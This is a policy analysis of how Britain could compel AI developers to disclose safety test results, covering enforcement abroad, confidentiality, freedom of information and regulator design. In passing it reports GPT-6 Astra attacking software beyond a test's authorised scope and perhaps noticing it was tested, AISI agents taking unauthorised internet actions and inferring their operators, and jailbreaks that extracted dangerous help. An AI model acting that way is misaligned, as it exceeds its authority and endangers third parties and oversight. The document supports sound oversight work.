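The American court dismissed 4chan's lawsuit on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reported the judge's view that the forums could defend themselves in British courts. If Ofcom won there, it would probably have to enforce the judgment in the United States, where the forums could then ask the courts for protection.

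Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. Ofcom said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quoted the judge's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. The judge did not need these remarks to decide the case, and he did not rule on whether Ofcom had violated the Constitution. But Byrne is probably right that Ofcom would struggle to collect its fines in America. AISI would have the same difficulty, because a fine for withholding test results would also be a foreign penalty, even if it had nothing to do with free speech.

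On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines imposed under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors, and three were still running unchanged.

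The law can work even when a fine goes unpaid. LBC reported that a company called AVS introduced age checks without paying its penalty. Byrne estimates that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and says that only four refused, all of them his clients. Although he is not a neutral source, and some of the other platforms may have blocked British users instead of complying, open defiance seems to be rare.

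### Companies with business in Britain

Ofcom has done better against companies with more to lose. In February 2026 it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X demanding data on how much material they had removed or restricted, how many users, including children, had seen it, and what happened when people appealed, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*. The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog over online safety* reported that X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and claimed that complying would cost millions of pounds.

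The companies took their objections to the High Court in London and lost on 30 October. The judges left it to Ofcom to decide what information it needed, and would have intervened only if its decision was irrational. Ofcom did not need to have a specific task in mind, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data*. The judges decided for themselves whether the notices were proportionate, but the companies had not shown how much work the notices added to what the Act already required. If its own statute had similar wording, AISI could expect a court to defer to it on which test records it needs.

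The companies also argued that Ofcom was evading the limits of the Act's separate rules on transparency reports. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the court disagreed because those rules are about publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. Parliament could likewise give AISI a power to require information in confidence, alongside a narrower duty on developers to publish.

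Winning in court can take a regulator a long time. More than eight months passed between Ofcom's notices and the judgment, and by then an AI developer might have replaced the model. An AI Act should therefore require a company to answer while its legal challenge continues, unless a court orders otherwise. Disputes over fines can last even longer. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok*. Howse (2026) reported in *TikTok ruling on child-privacy fine sets precedent for online platforms* that the two sides were still in court more than three years later over whether the regulator had the power to issue the fine, though judges had rejected TikTok's argument.

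Meta is also challenging how Ofcom uses worldwide revenue to calculate fees and fines. It argues that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties of unprecedented size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The court had not ruled by the end of October. Parliament could avoid a similar dispute by defining turnover in the AI Act itself.

### Which AI developers Britain could reach

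None of the five best-known Western developers is much like 4chan. Google DeepMind is the easiest to reach because its head office is in London, although its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Meta also has many British staff and a large advertising business in the UK, and it has shown that it will fight a notice in the London courts rather than ignore it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed. Both are American companies with most of their researchers in California, but they have London offices and British customers, and both have signed agreements with the government. Their position is closer to Meta's than to 4chan's, though a British court could seize less from them than from Meta. xAI is harder to place because it belongs to the same group as X, which has British users and advertisers, but a notice addressed to X would not necessarily cover records held by another company in the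 group. An AI Act should therefore apply to corporate groups.

A rough calculation shows why these differences matter. Leaving aside principle and reputation, a company will answer a notice if

cost of answering < the smaller of F and (A + V)

where F is the fine it expects for refusing, A is the value of the British assets that a court could seize, and V is the value of its future business in Britain. Suppose that a developer expects a fine of £1 billion, has £50 million of assets in Britain and values its future business here at £600 million. It would leave Britain rather than pay the whole fine, so the threat is worth £650 million to AISI, not £1 billion. That is still ample if answering costs the company £5 million in staff time, legal fees and the risk of leaks. 4chan has no British assets and, by its lawyer's account, has already accepted the risk that Ofcom will block it, so even a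 small request can cost it more than refusing.

The AI equivalent of 4chan would be a developer that does no business in Britain and lets anyone download its model for free. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw their services from a site. Such an order could hurt a developer that sells access to its model, but it would have little effect on one that gives its model away.

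### Apple and the reaction in Washington

The American government has more influence over British demands than 4chan does, as the Home Office learned in 2025. That February, The Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give British authorities access to customers' encrypted cloud data. The order was reportedly made under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and covered users worldwide. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading most of a customer's stored data. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain rather than build a way around it, and challenged the order before a tribunal.

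Trump compared the demand to something one would hear about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, asked government lawyers whether it breached a US-UK agreement on access to data. In August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users' data.

The episode suggests that the US government can make Britain back down even when the company has shops, staff and revenue in the UK. It is weaker evidence that US pressure would defeat a requirement to disclose test results, because Apple would have had to weaken a product that Americans use, whereas a developer could send AISI a confidential report without changing its product. American officials might still object to what the report contained.

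Secrecy made the Apple dispute worse, because companies that receive such orders are normally forbidden to reveal them. An AI Act that stopped a developer from telling its own government about a notice would invite the same suspicion. Some members of Congress already want to retaliate against foreign regulators. According to Byrne, two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign "censors" in federal court. Neither was law when he described them in October. A demand for the results of hacking tests is hard to describe as censorship, but British drafters would be wise to avoid notices that concern what a model may say.

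### What an enforceable AI notice would need

A company's connection to Britain has to be strong enough that it would lose something by ignoring a notice. The Online Safety Act relies partly on how many British users a service has, which would not work for a model kept out of Britain, as Mythos 5.1 was in September 2026. A wider test of whether the company does business in Britain would work better. An AI Act could define that as any part of its corporate group having an office or paying customers in Britain. 4chan's response suggests that AISI would gain little from sending notices to developers with no British business.

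AISI would also need someone to send the notice to. The law could require each developer to register a British address for legal documents in advance, which would prevent disputes over whether an email counts as formal delivery. Each developer should also name a senior manager with authority over its test records. The Online Safety Act does not require such a manager to live in Britain, and for AI the right person will often be in California, since a sales director in London probably cannot order engineers in San Francisco to hand over their logs.

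Fines should be a share of the whole group's turnover, and the fine for hiding a result should be at least as large as the fine for the breach it would reveal. Daily penalties should continue until the company answers, instead of stopping after 60 days as 4chan's did. The government could exclude a company from new public contracts while it refuses to answer. This would not need an American court's help, and it would disrupt public services less than a complete ban.

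The clause on foreign law would be the hardest to draft. The Online Safety Act's information provisions have no specific defence for a company whose own government forbids it to answer. The closest defence covers a company that could not reasonably comply on time but has since taken all reasonable steps to do so. An AI Act could be more precise, excusing a company only for records that a binding foreign law prevents it from sending, and only if it identified the law, supplied everything else and applied for permission to send the rest. An informal request from a foreign government would not excuse it.

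Suppose AISI sends a notice on 1 June with a deadline of 15 June, and an American order prohibits exporting transcripts of successful cyber-attacks. The company must tell AISI about the order by 5 June. By 15 June it must send its scores, settings and scoring rules, with a list of the transcripts it is withholding, and apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence to export them. It pays no fine for the missing transcripts while it waits for a decision. If the Commerce Department refuses the licence, AISI goes without the transcripts but knows how many there are and which tests they came from. If there is no order and the White House has only telephoned to ask the company not to cooperate, the 15 June deadline stands.

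## What to publish and what to keep confidential

A law requiring developers to send AISI their test results would leave open who else may see them. A record that helps a regulator judge a danger can also help a criminal cause it. British nuclear law has dealt with such records for decades.

### How nuclear law divides the safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites. It can see an operator's whole safety case, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary.

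Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to each licence. The standard conditions require the operator to produce safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning, and to give ONR copies of any safety documents it specifies. The Energy Act 2013 also lets ONR serve a notice requiring information it needs for its work. Breaking a licence condition or failing to comply with a notice is a crime.

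The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose anything that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends to prejudice that security or is reckless about whether they might. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Officials can still publish, because someone who takes proper care but misjudges the risk commits no offence.

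Suppose a safety case shows that a reactor would overheat if two particular pumps failed together. ONR needs to know which pumps they are and how the operator protects them. The public version can explain that the plant has back-up cooling and that ONR judged it adequate, without telling a saboteur which pumps to attack. The public sees the most detail when a company submits a new reactor design for ONR's generic design assessment, a review that comes before any site licence. The company publishes its safety reports with the sensitive passages removed and invites comments. For existing plants, people mostly rely on ONR's summaries of its own decisions.

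An AI law could copy this division, but it would need its own offence because the 2001 Act protects only nuclear secrets. The Official Secrets Act 1989 already forbids civil servants to leak material that is likely to lead to a crime, which would cover a working attack method but probably not a developer's trade secrets. The new offence should apply only to people who receive records through the new power. If it applied to everyone, it could also catch independent researchers who find a flaw themselves and publish it.

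Nuclear secrets also stay sensitive for much longer than AI ones. A reactor may run for 40 years with its pumps in the same place, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. Much of what AISI has to keep secret at first could therefore be safe to publish less than a year later.

### What AISI publishes now

No statute specifies what AISI should publish. AISI sometimes names a model and publishes its scores, but at other times ministers will not even confirm that AISI has the model.

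The Mythos Preview results illustrate the first approach. In April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI gave the computing budget, noted that performance was still improving when the budget ran out, and named a second simulation that the model had failed. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can work out that the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. AISI left out the working details of the attack and gave no results on safeguards or on chemical and biological weapons.

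In September AISI published a finding that was more awkward for a developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of a security test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a simulation, with the filters that normally block such behaviour switched off, the model completed one of these attacks in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security did not give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. AISI also disclosed its test's main weakness, that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

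AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September but did not publish these figures until 28 September. The delay mattered less because Gooding's article on the release, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, had already outlined the problem.

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is much less specific. It pools two years of results from more than 30 systems and describes only a subset of the tasks that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. According to DSIT's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. DSIT also said that AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection "still varies across companies". It did not name the companies with the weakest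 protection.

Ministers are even more secretive about access. In January, Narayan refused to give a running commentary, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to the UK Parliament record. The commercial reason is sound before a launch, because competitors who learn that AISI has a company's next model can infer that a release is near. But the MP had asked about models that were already public. Narayan did not follow the rule himself in October, when he announced that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon.

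AISI's most open publication so far is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It names both models and reports that they broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, on every completed run. AISI also disclosed its own mistake, despite the risk to its reputation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a wrongly configured router had let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

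### Reasons for secrecy

On its first anniversary in 2024, AISI said it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, mainly meant material that could help an attacker. This is the strongest reason for confidentiality, but it applies far more to methods than to scores, because someone who learns that a model succeeds 30% of the time still has to make it succeed.

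Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. This is most dangerous in tests of safeguards, because it hides weakness. Suppose AISI has 200 prompts designed to extract dangerous help, and a model refuses 60% of prompts it has never seen. If 150 of the prompts have leaked and the model has learned to refuse all of those, it will refuse 180 of the 200, and AISI will record a 90% refusal rate. OpenAI guards against a similar problem in its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that half the prompts in one set of safeguard tests came from an automated attacker that the company had not used to produce training data.

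A spoiled test can take months to replace. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold results, because a score reveals little about how a company trained its model. The supporting records may reveal more, such as the software the company built to help the model perform at its best. AISI can usually publish the score without disclosing that software.

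The last reason for confidentiality is candour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. A company that fears embarrassment may share less, and an engineer who expects to read her doubts in a newspaper may stop writing them down. This is a good reason to protect internal discussion, but it does not justify withholding test scores, which the company needs for its own decisions anyway.

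### Reasons for openness

The September findings show the value of outside checking. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to launch unauthorised attacks. Both findings may be right, since the tasks were so different, but a customer who had read only the system card would have had a much more favourable view of the model.

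Publishing test results can also correct exaggerated claims. When sceptics suggested that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do, analysts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled all the public evidence they could find. They could not have used results that only governments had seen. Experts can disagree even about evidence that regulators have accepted, as they did over Tamiflu, so AISI should not be the only body able to examine important results.

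MPs need to know whether AISI is getting access in time and whether companies fix what it finds, but not how to break a model's safeguards. At present they struggle even to get a meeting with AISI. Byrne complained in September that when AISI finally answered his committee's request, it offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

Buyers would benefit from test results that name the companies. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would need to know which supplier's safeguards failed, under what conditions, and whether the supplier has since fixed them. Knowing only that protection varies between companies would not help it choose.

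Finally, publicity puts pressure on companies to fix faults. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, and AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on adapting such practices to AI safeguards. This pressure matters more for a company that would rather launch on time than for one that already fixes what AISI finds.

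### Three findings, three answers

These reasons conflict in the abstract, but much less so once the finding is specific.

In one capability score, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security reported. Attackers learn from this that such attacks are becoming cheap, but not how to carry them out, and the version on sale has safeguards that AISI's version lacked. Defenders learn that they must act quickly. Alongside the result, the NCSC urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they cannot monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin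 en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. Few organisations would have acted on that advice without the evidence behind it.

AISI should normally publish capability scores promptly. A warning can be published even before a score. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion and almost four weeks before Astra's release (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

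At the other extreme, a working method of defeating safeguards should plainly stay secret for as long as it works. In the spring, AISI's staff showed The New York Times how a custom algorithm could extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot by bombarding it with automated prompts. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders would learn little more from the exact prompts than from knowing that the safeguards failed and how many hours of effort it took.

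It is harder to decide what to do with a general technique. In February 2026 AISI published one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates ways to get past even the best-defended systems. When a technique threatens many companies' models, it may be impossible to privately warn everyone who has to defend against it. But leaving out a few details when publishing offers less protection than it used to. AISI has tested whether AI programming agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, and the same kind of agent might reconstruct a jailbreak from a partial description.

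Officials can also misjudge which details are harmless. In 2025 AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. Its experts then combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)). AISI should therefore treat even flaws that seem minor as sensitive until the developer has fixed them.

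The ChatGPT Agent case is also an example of the third kind of finding, a failed safeguard that the developer has since repaired. OpenAI published an account of the attack in September 2025, about two months after the joint work in July. The account was useful to other developers building similar products, and it gave customers some evidence that government testing worked. Once a developer has repaired a safeguard, there is little reason to keep the failure secret beyond sparing the company embarrassment.

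Somebody has to check that a fault has been repaired before the details are published. AISI could not confirm OpenAI's final fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, so publishing the details on the company's word alone would have been reckless. Old faults can also return in new models, so OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found earlier. The developer of an open-weight model can repair the official copy but not the copies people have already downloaded, so AISI should withhold a dangerous method for as long as those copies remain useful.

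### What freedom of information law would release

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask the Cabinet Office for information that AISI holds. The department normally has 20 working days to answer, but can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. Some exemptions are absolute, while others apply only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. If the existence of a record is itself sensitive, the department can refuse to confirm or deny holding it.

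Suppose a journalist asks for everything AISI holds on a new model. Different parts of the file would fall under different exemptions:

- AISI's own scores. The department can withhold information that AISI already intended to publish, and some results of continuing research, but both exemptions are subject to the public interest.
- Transcripts of successful attacks. The exemptions for national security and the prevention of crime would probably apply. Both require a public-interest judgement, though it is hard to imagine one that favoured releasing a working attack.
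- Anything from the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Information that the security agencies supply, or that relates to them, is absolutely exempt. The NCSC helped to review the design of Zero Energy, so its comments would stay secret however harmless they were.
- The developer's test records. There is an absolute exemption for confidential information if releasing it would give the developer a valid legal claim, and a weaker one for trade secrets and commercial interests.
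- Findings from American government testers. The department could cite harm to international relations, again subject to the public interest.

The confidentiality exemption covers only information that came from somebody else, so it protects a developer's report but not AISI's own tests of the same model. AISI could not keep an embarrassing result secret merely by promising the company that it would.

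If the department refuses, the journalist can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. Public-interest judgements also change with time, so a refusal that was proper before a launch might be hard to defend a year later, when the developer has withdrawn the model.

A developer might reasonably find this protection too uncertain for its most sensitive records. A confidentiality clause in the new Act would exempt those records absolutely, much as three American states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Parliament should limit the clause to attack methods, trade secrets and test questions still in use, and expressly allow AISI to publish scores and warnings. A ban on disclosing anything a developer supplied would let a company hide a bad result by sending it to AISI.

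### The danger of one large store

A collection of every developer's most alarming test records would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Suppose that five developers each face a 2% chance a year of having their records stolen. On average, thieves would steal 0.1 sets of records a year, and if the break-ins are independent, the chance of all five sets being stolen in the same year is practically zero. If AISI also keeps a copy of all five sets and faces the same 2% risk, the average doubles to 0.2, and the chance of losing all five at once rises to 2%.

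AISI has good security staff, but its record gives some cause for concern. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which an AI agent, confined to a test environment, worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the timeline of its research. AISI admitted in its *Incident Report* that it had discovered the unauthorised actions agents took in July through general security monitoring. It had nothing designed to monitor that evaluation as it ran. The agents had not attacked AISI's own systems, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. In an October update on its security, AISI acknowledged that work remained.

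Other parts of government are under attack too. TRT Haber reported that in late November an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of benefit claimants off from many online services for days.

AISI can reduce the danger by copying fewer records and leaving out the most dangerous ones, so that a thief who broke in would get less. Its staff could read transcripts of successful attacks at the developer's offices, or through a secure connection that does not allow downloads, and keep only their notes. Freedom of information law covers only what a public authority holds, so AISI would also have fewer dangerous records to defend against requests. AISI should set a deletion date for the records it does keep. The developer would have to preserve the originals so that AISI could check them later.

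### A tiered scheme

The following scheme gives each recipient the information it needs to do its job. The time limits are suggestions, and Parliament could let ministers adjust them by regulation.

| Material | AISI | Regulators and security agencies | Parliamentary committee, in confidence | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, settings and number of runs | By the legal deadline | Within a day if the danger is serious | Every three months | At release, or within six months if the model stays restricted |
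| Transcripts and working attack methods | On request, without copying where possible | Only those needed for defence | A description of the danger | Not while they could cause serious harm |
| Safeguard failure, not repaired | At once | A warning to those at risk | The developer's name and the age of the fault | After 90 days, without the method |
| Safeguard failure, repaired | With evidence of the repair | If they received the warning | Every three months | A general description 30 days after AISI confirms the repair |
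| Test questions and answers | On request | Only if they run the test | No | When testers retire the test, if the answers are harmless |

Regulators would usually receive conclusions instead of raw records. A financial regulator needs to know that a model can break into a certain kind of payment system and which banks should act first. The NCSC may also need the method, because its experts have to work out how to block it. Foreign counterparts could get the same material under a written agreement. AISI already shares its findings with companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), so the main change would be to set rules for this sharing.

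The six-month limit for restricted models is based on AISI's finding in the summer of 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. After about six months, criminals may be able to download a model with similar abilities, so secrecy then offers little protection and defenders need the information. AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability. It could therefore be allowed to extend the period once, by three months, if it gave its reasons to the committee.

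The natural recipient in Parliament is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already read secret material under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The committee does not routinely oversee AISI, but it and the prime minister could agree to add AISI's security work to its remit. Every three months, the committee would get a list of the models AISI had tested, showing how many days AISI had each one before launch, which requests companies had refused and which faults they had not fixed. Byrne's committee could receive the same list with the secret entries removed. If this arrangement had existed in September, MPs could have learned that Mythos 5.1 was missing without relying on the press.

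Naming a developer that has left a fault unrepaired for 90 days is the most contentious part of the scheme, because it tells criminals whose system has a fault they could exploit. But AISI has already announced that it can get round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so criminals know that such faults exist. Naming the developer gives them only a little more information, and it puts much more pressure on the company to repair the fault. AISI should still be able to postpone publication if the fault could help someone kill large numbers of people.

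Suppose a developer sends AISI test results on 4 May for a model due for release on 1 June. The model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 3% with them. The developer also reports a jailbreak that it has not managed to fix. AISI warns the NCSC on 5 May and publishes both scores, with the test settings, on 1 June. If the developer fixes the jailbreak and AISI confirms the fix on 10 July, AISI publishes a general description of the jailbreak on 9 August. If the jailbreak still works on 2 August, AISI announces that the model has an unfixed weakness in its cyber safeguards but keeps the method confidential.

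## British proposals and the choice between AISI and a new regulator

If Parliament requires developers to disclose test results, it must also decide who receives them and who penalises companies that refuse. Four British reports, published between September 2024 and November 2026, suggest answers. They differ on what developers should disclose, but all four would leave penalties to somebody other than AISI.

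### What the four reports propose

The Tony Blair Institute wrote its paper with academics from Oxford and Cambridge while Keir Starmer's government was drafting an AI bill. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the bill would have legally obliged companies to keep their promises to submit models for testing. Jackson also relayed a claim by anonymous Labour sources that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration.

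The institute wanted a law making AISI independent of ministers. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data independently of the health department, while the Information Commissioner has the enforcement powers. As a warning, the institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government had planned to make independent but never did. The institute thought this had made the centre less effective.

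The Ada Lovelace Institute's report, published on 13 July 2026, praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI disconnected from anyone who could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, published a much wider report that covers biometric data and automated decisions as well as frontier models. The committee noted that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or prevent the release of a dangerous one, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

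The most detailed plan came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that the committee found each company setting its own safety threshold and judging whether its models met it. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

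| Report | What developers would supply | Who would hold the powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Their models' capabilities and limitations, with the details left to later rules | Existing regulators, with ministers filling the gap at first | Penalties based on AISI's evidence |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2026 | Access to models for testing | A dedicated AI regulator | Conditions on release, and intervention when it finds harm |
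| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Whatever its transparency rules specify | A single independent oversight body | Sanctions set by statute |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | Evidence for safety claims, access for independent evaluators, reports of incidents and near misses | A new regulator, separate from AISI | Pausing training, blocking a release, suspending a service |

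None of these proposals is quite a narrow duty to disclose existing test results. The proposal from Byrne's committee comes close, because a developer could hardly substantiate a safety claim without disclosing the tests behind it. A company might try to avoid disclosure by claiming very little about safety, but the committee would also require an independently scrutinised safety assessment before anyone deployed a high-risk system.

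The committee's other powers would be much harder to use. The main developers train their models in the United States, where a British regulator could not easily stop a training run. The Tony Blair Institute doubted that Britain could block a release worldwide, and pointed out that restricting a model only in Britain would do little for safety. It also feared that other governments would copy a British demand for very deep access. These are reasons to draft the disclosure duty so that it can stand alone. If one bill contained both the disclosure duty and the power to halt training, the companies and the White House might defeat the whole bill to block the power to halt training.

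Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a private member's bill in September to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Officials would need developers' test results to monitor precursors, so the bill would have to include an information power of some kind. But the bill has no government backing, and private members' bills rarely become law without it.

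### Why existing regulators cannot fill the gap

Some politicians would prefer no new regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles to AI and balance those principles against their duties to promote growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The government takes the same view of most AI systems.

There is no regulator to ask about a model that is still in development. An Ofcom official told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level", and only in the sectors that Parliament has given it. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could currently stop a company from deploying a risky system. His one example, in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), was a set of conditions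 on automated decision-making in a data protection law.

Narayan compared AI to the internet rather than to medicine, and argued that AISI should study models before release while regulators punished breaches of the law afterwards. But if AISI finds before a launch that a model is very good at hacking, no company has yet broken any law, so no regulator has a reason to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute described this gap.

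### The case for giving AISI the power

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed making AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour website LabourList, called AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its expertise.

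The argument is stronger than its short treatment in either place suggests. Many of AISI's 100 or more technical staff can interpret developers' test records because they run similar tests themselves, and no other British authority has a comparable team. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool. If it needed 40 people who could interpret the transcript of a cyber-attack and hired half of them from AISI, AISI could lose almost a fifth of its technical staff, and neither team would be as strong as AISI's is now.

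AISI could also start sooner than a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, which opposes making AISI a regulator, expected a new regulatory body to take several years to set up. In that time, Britain could miss the test results for several generations of models. And if AISI could act on its own findings, the people who discover a danger could also respond to it.

AISI is a team in the prime minister's office, so a minister would legally hold the power. On 28 November Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss the risks of AI, and he will want their help with his international plans. If his office could also fine their companies for withholding test results, he might be lenient to keep their help, or threaten a fine to get something unrelated. Parliament could avoid this by turning AISI into a statutory body, but creating one and transferring the staff would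 use up some of the time that choosing AISI over a new regulator was supposed to save.

Independence could also slow a regulator's access to the prime minister. AISI's letter warning about AI that improves itself reached Burnham over a weekend, and he read parts of it to MPs on the Monday. A regulator at arm's length from government might have waited weeks for his attention. However, AISI published the letter because he asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked a warning could choose not to ask.

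AISI could probably hold a power to require test results without losing developers' trust, provided that another body imposed the fines. The Tony Blair Institute's warning that AISI would lose its standing with developers if it took on enforcement is plausible, but requiring evidence from a company is different from punishing it. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, can demand flight recorders and make witnesses answer questions. It does not punish anyone, since the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines, and the industry has worked with the Branch on those terms for decades.

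Another reason AISI would make an awkward enforcer is that it runs dangerous tests itself. In July, agents in its own evaluations took unauthorised actions on the internet. If AISI became the regulator, it would be penalising companies for the kind of mistake it had made itself, and nobody could penalise AISI.

### A new regulator with AISI as its analyst

Under the plan from Byrne's committee, as SCL summarised it, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee wants everyone affected to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. A company could appeal against a fine without damaging its relationship with the scientists who test its models. MPs could hold ministers responsible for badly set limits and the regulator responsible for failures of enforcement.

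A regulator would also be more independent than a team in Downing Street, though ministers would presumably still appoint its head and set its budget. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions towards safety testing. A compulsory levy would make the regulator less dependent on the Treasury. The companies would pay for their own supervision, as companies do under the Online Safety Act, but could not withhold the money when they disliked a decision.

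The effect on trust is less certain. If AISI analyses results for the regulator, an engineer who tells AISI about a problem in confidence has to assume that the regulator will hear of it, so keeping the two bodies separate would reassure nobody. Parliament could address this by barring the regulator from penalising a company on the basis of information it volunteered to AISI, unless the company had also broken its duty to disclose. AISI would need an exception for serious and immediate danger, when it should be free to tell the regulator everything.

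Involving two bodies would also be slower. In the earlier example, a company finishes its tests on 1 March and launches on 1 April. AISI, acting alone, would have the results by 17 March. If it had to ask a regulator to issue the notice, and the regulator's lawyers took a week, the results would arrive on 24 March, eight days before the launch. The delay would be shorter if the company sent its records to AISI directly and the regulator only received a copy of the notice.

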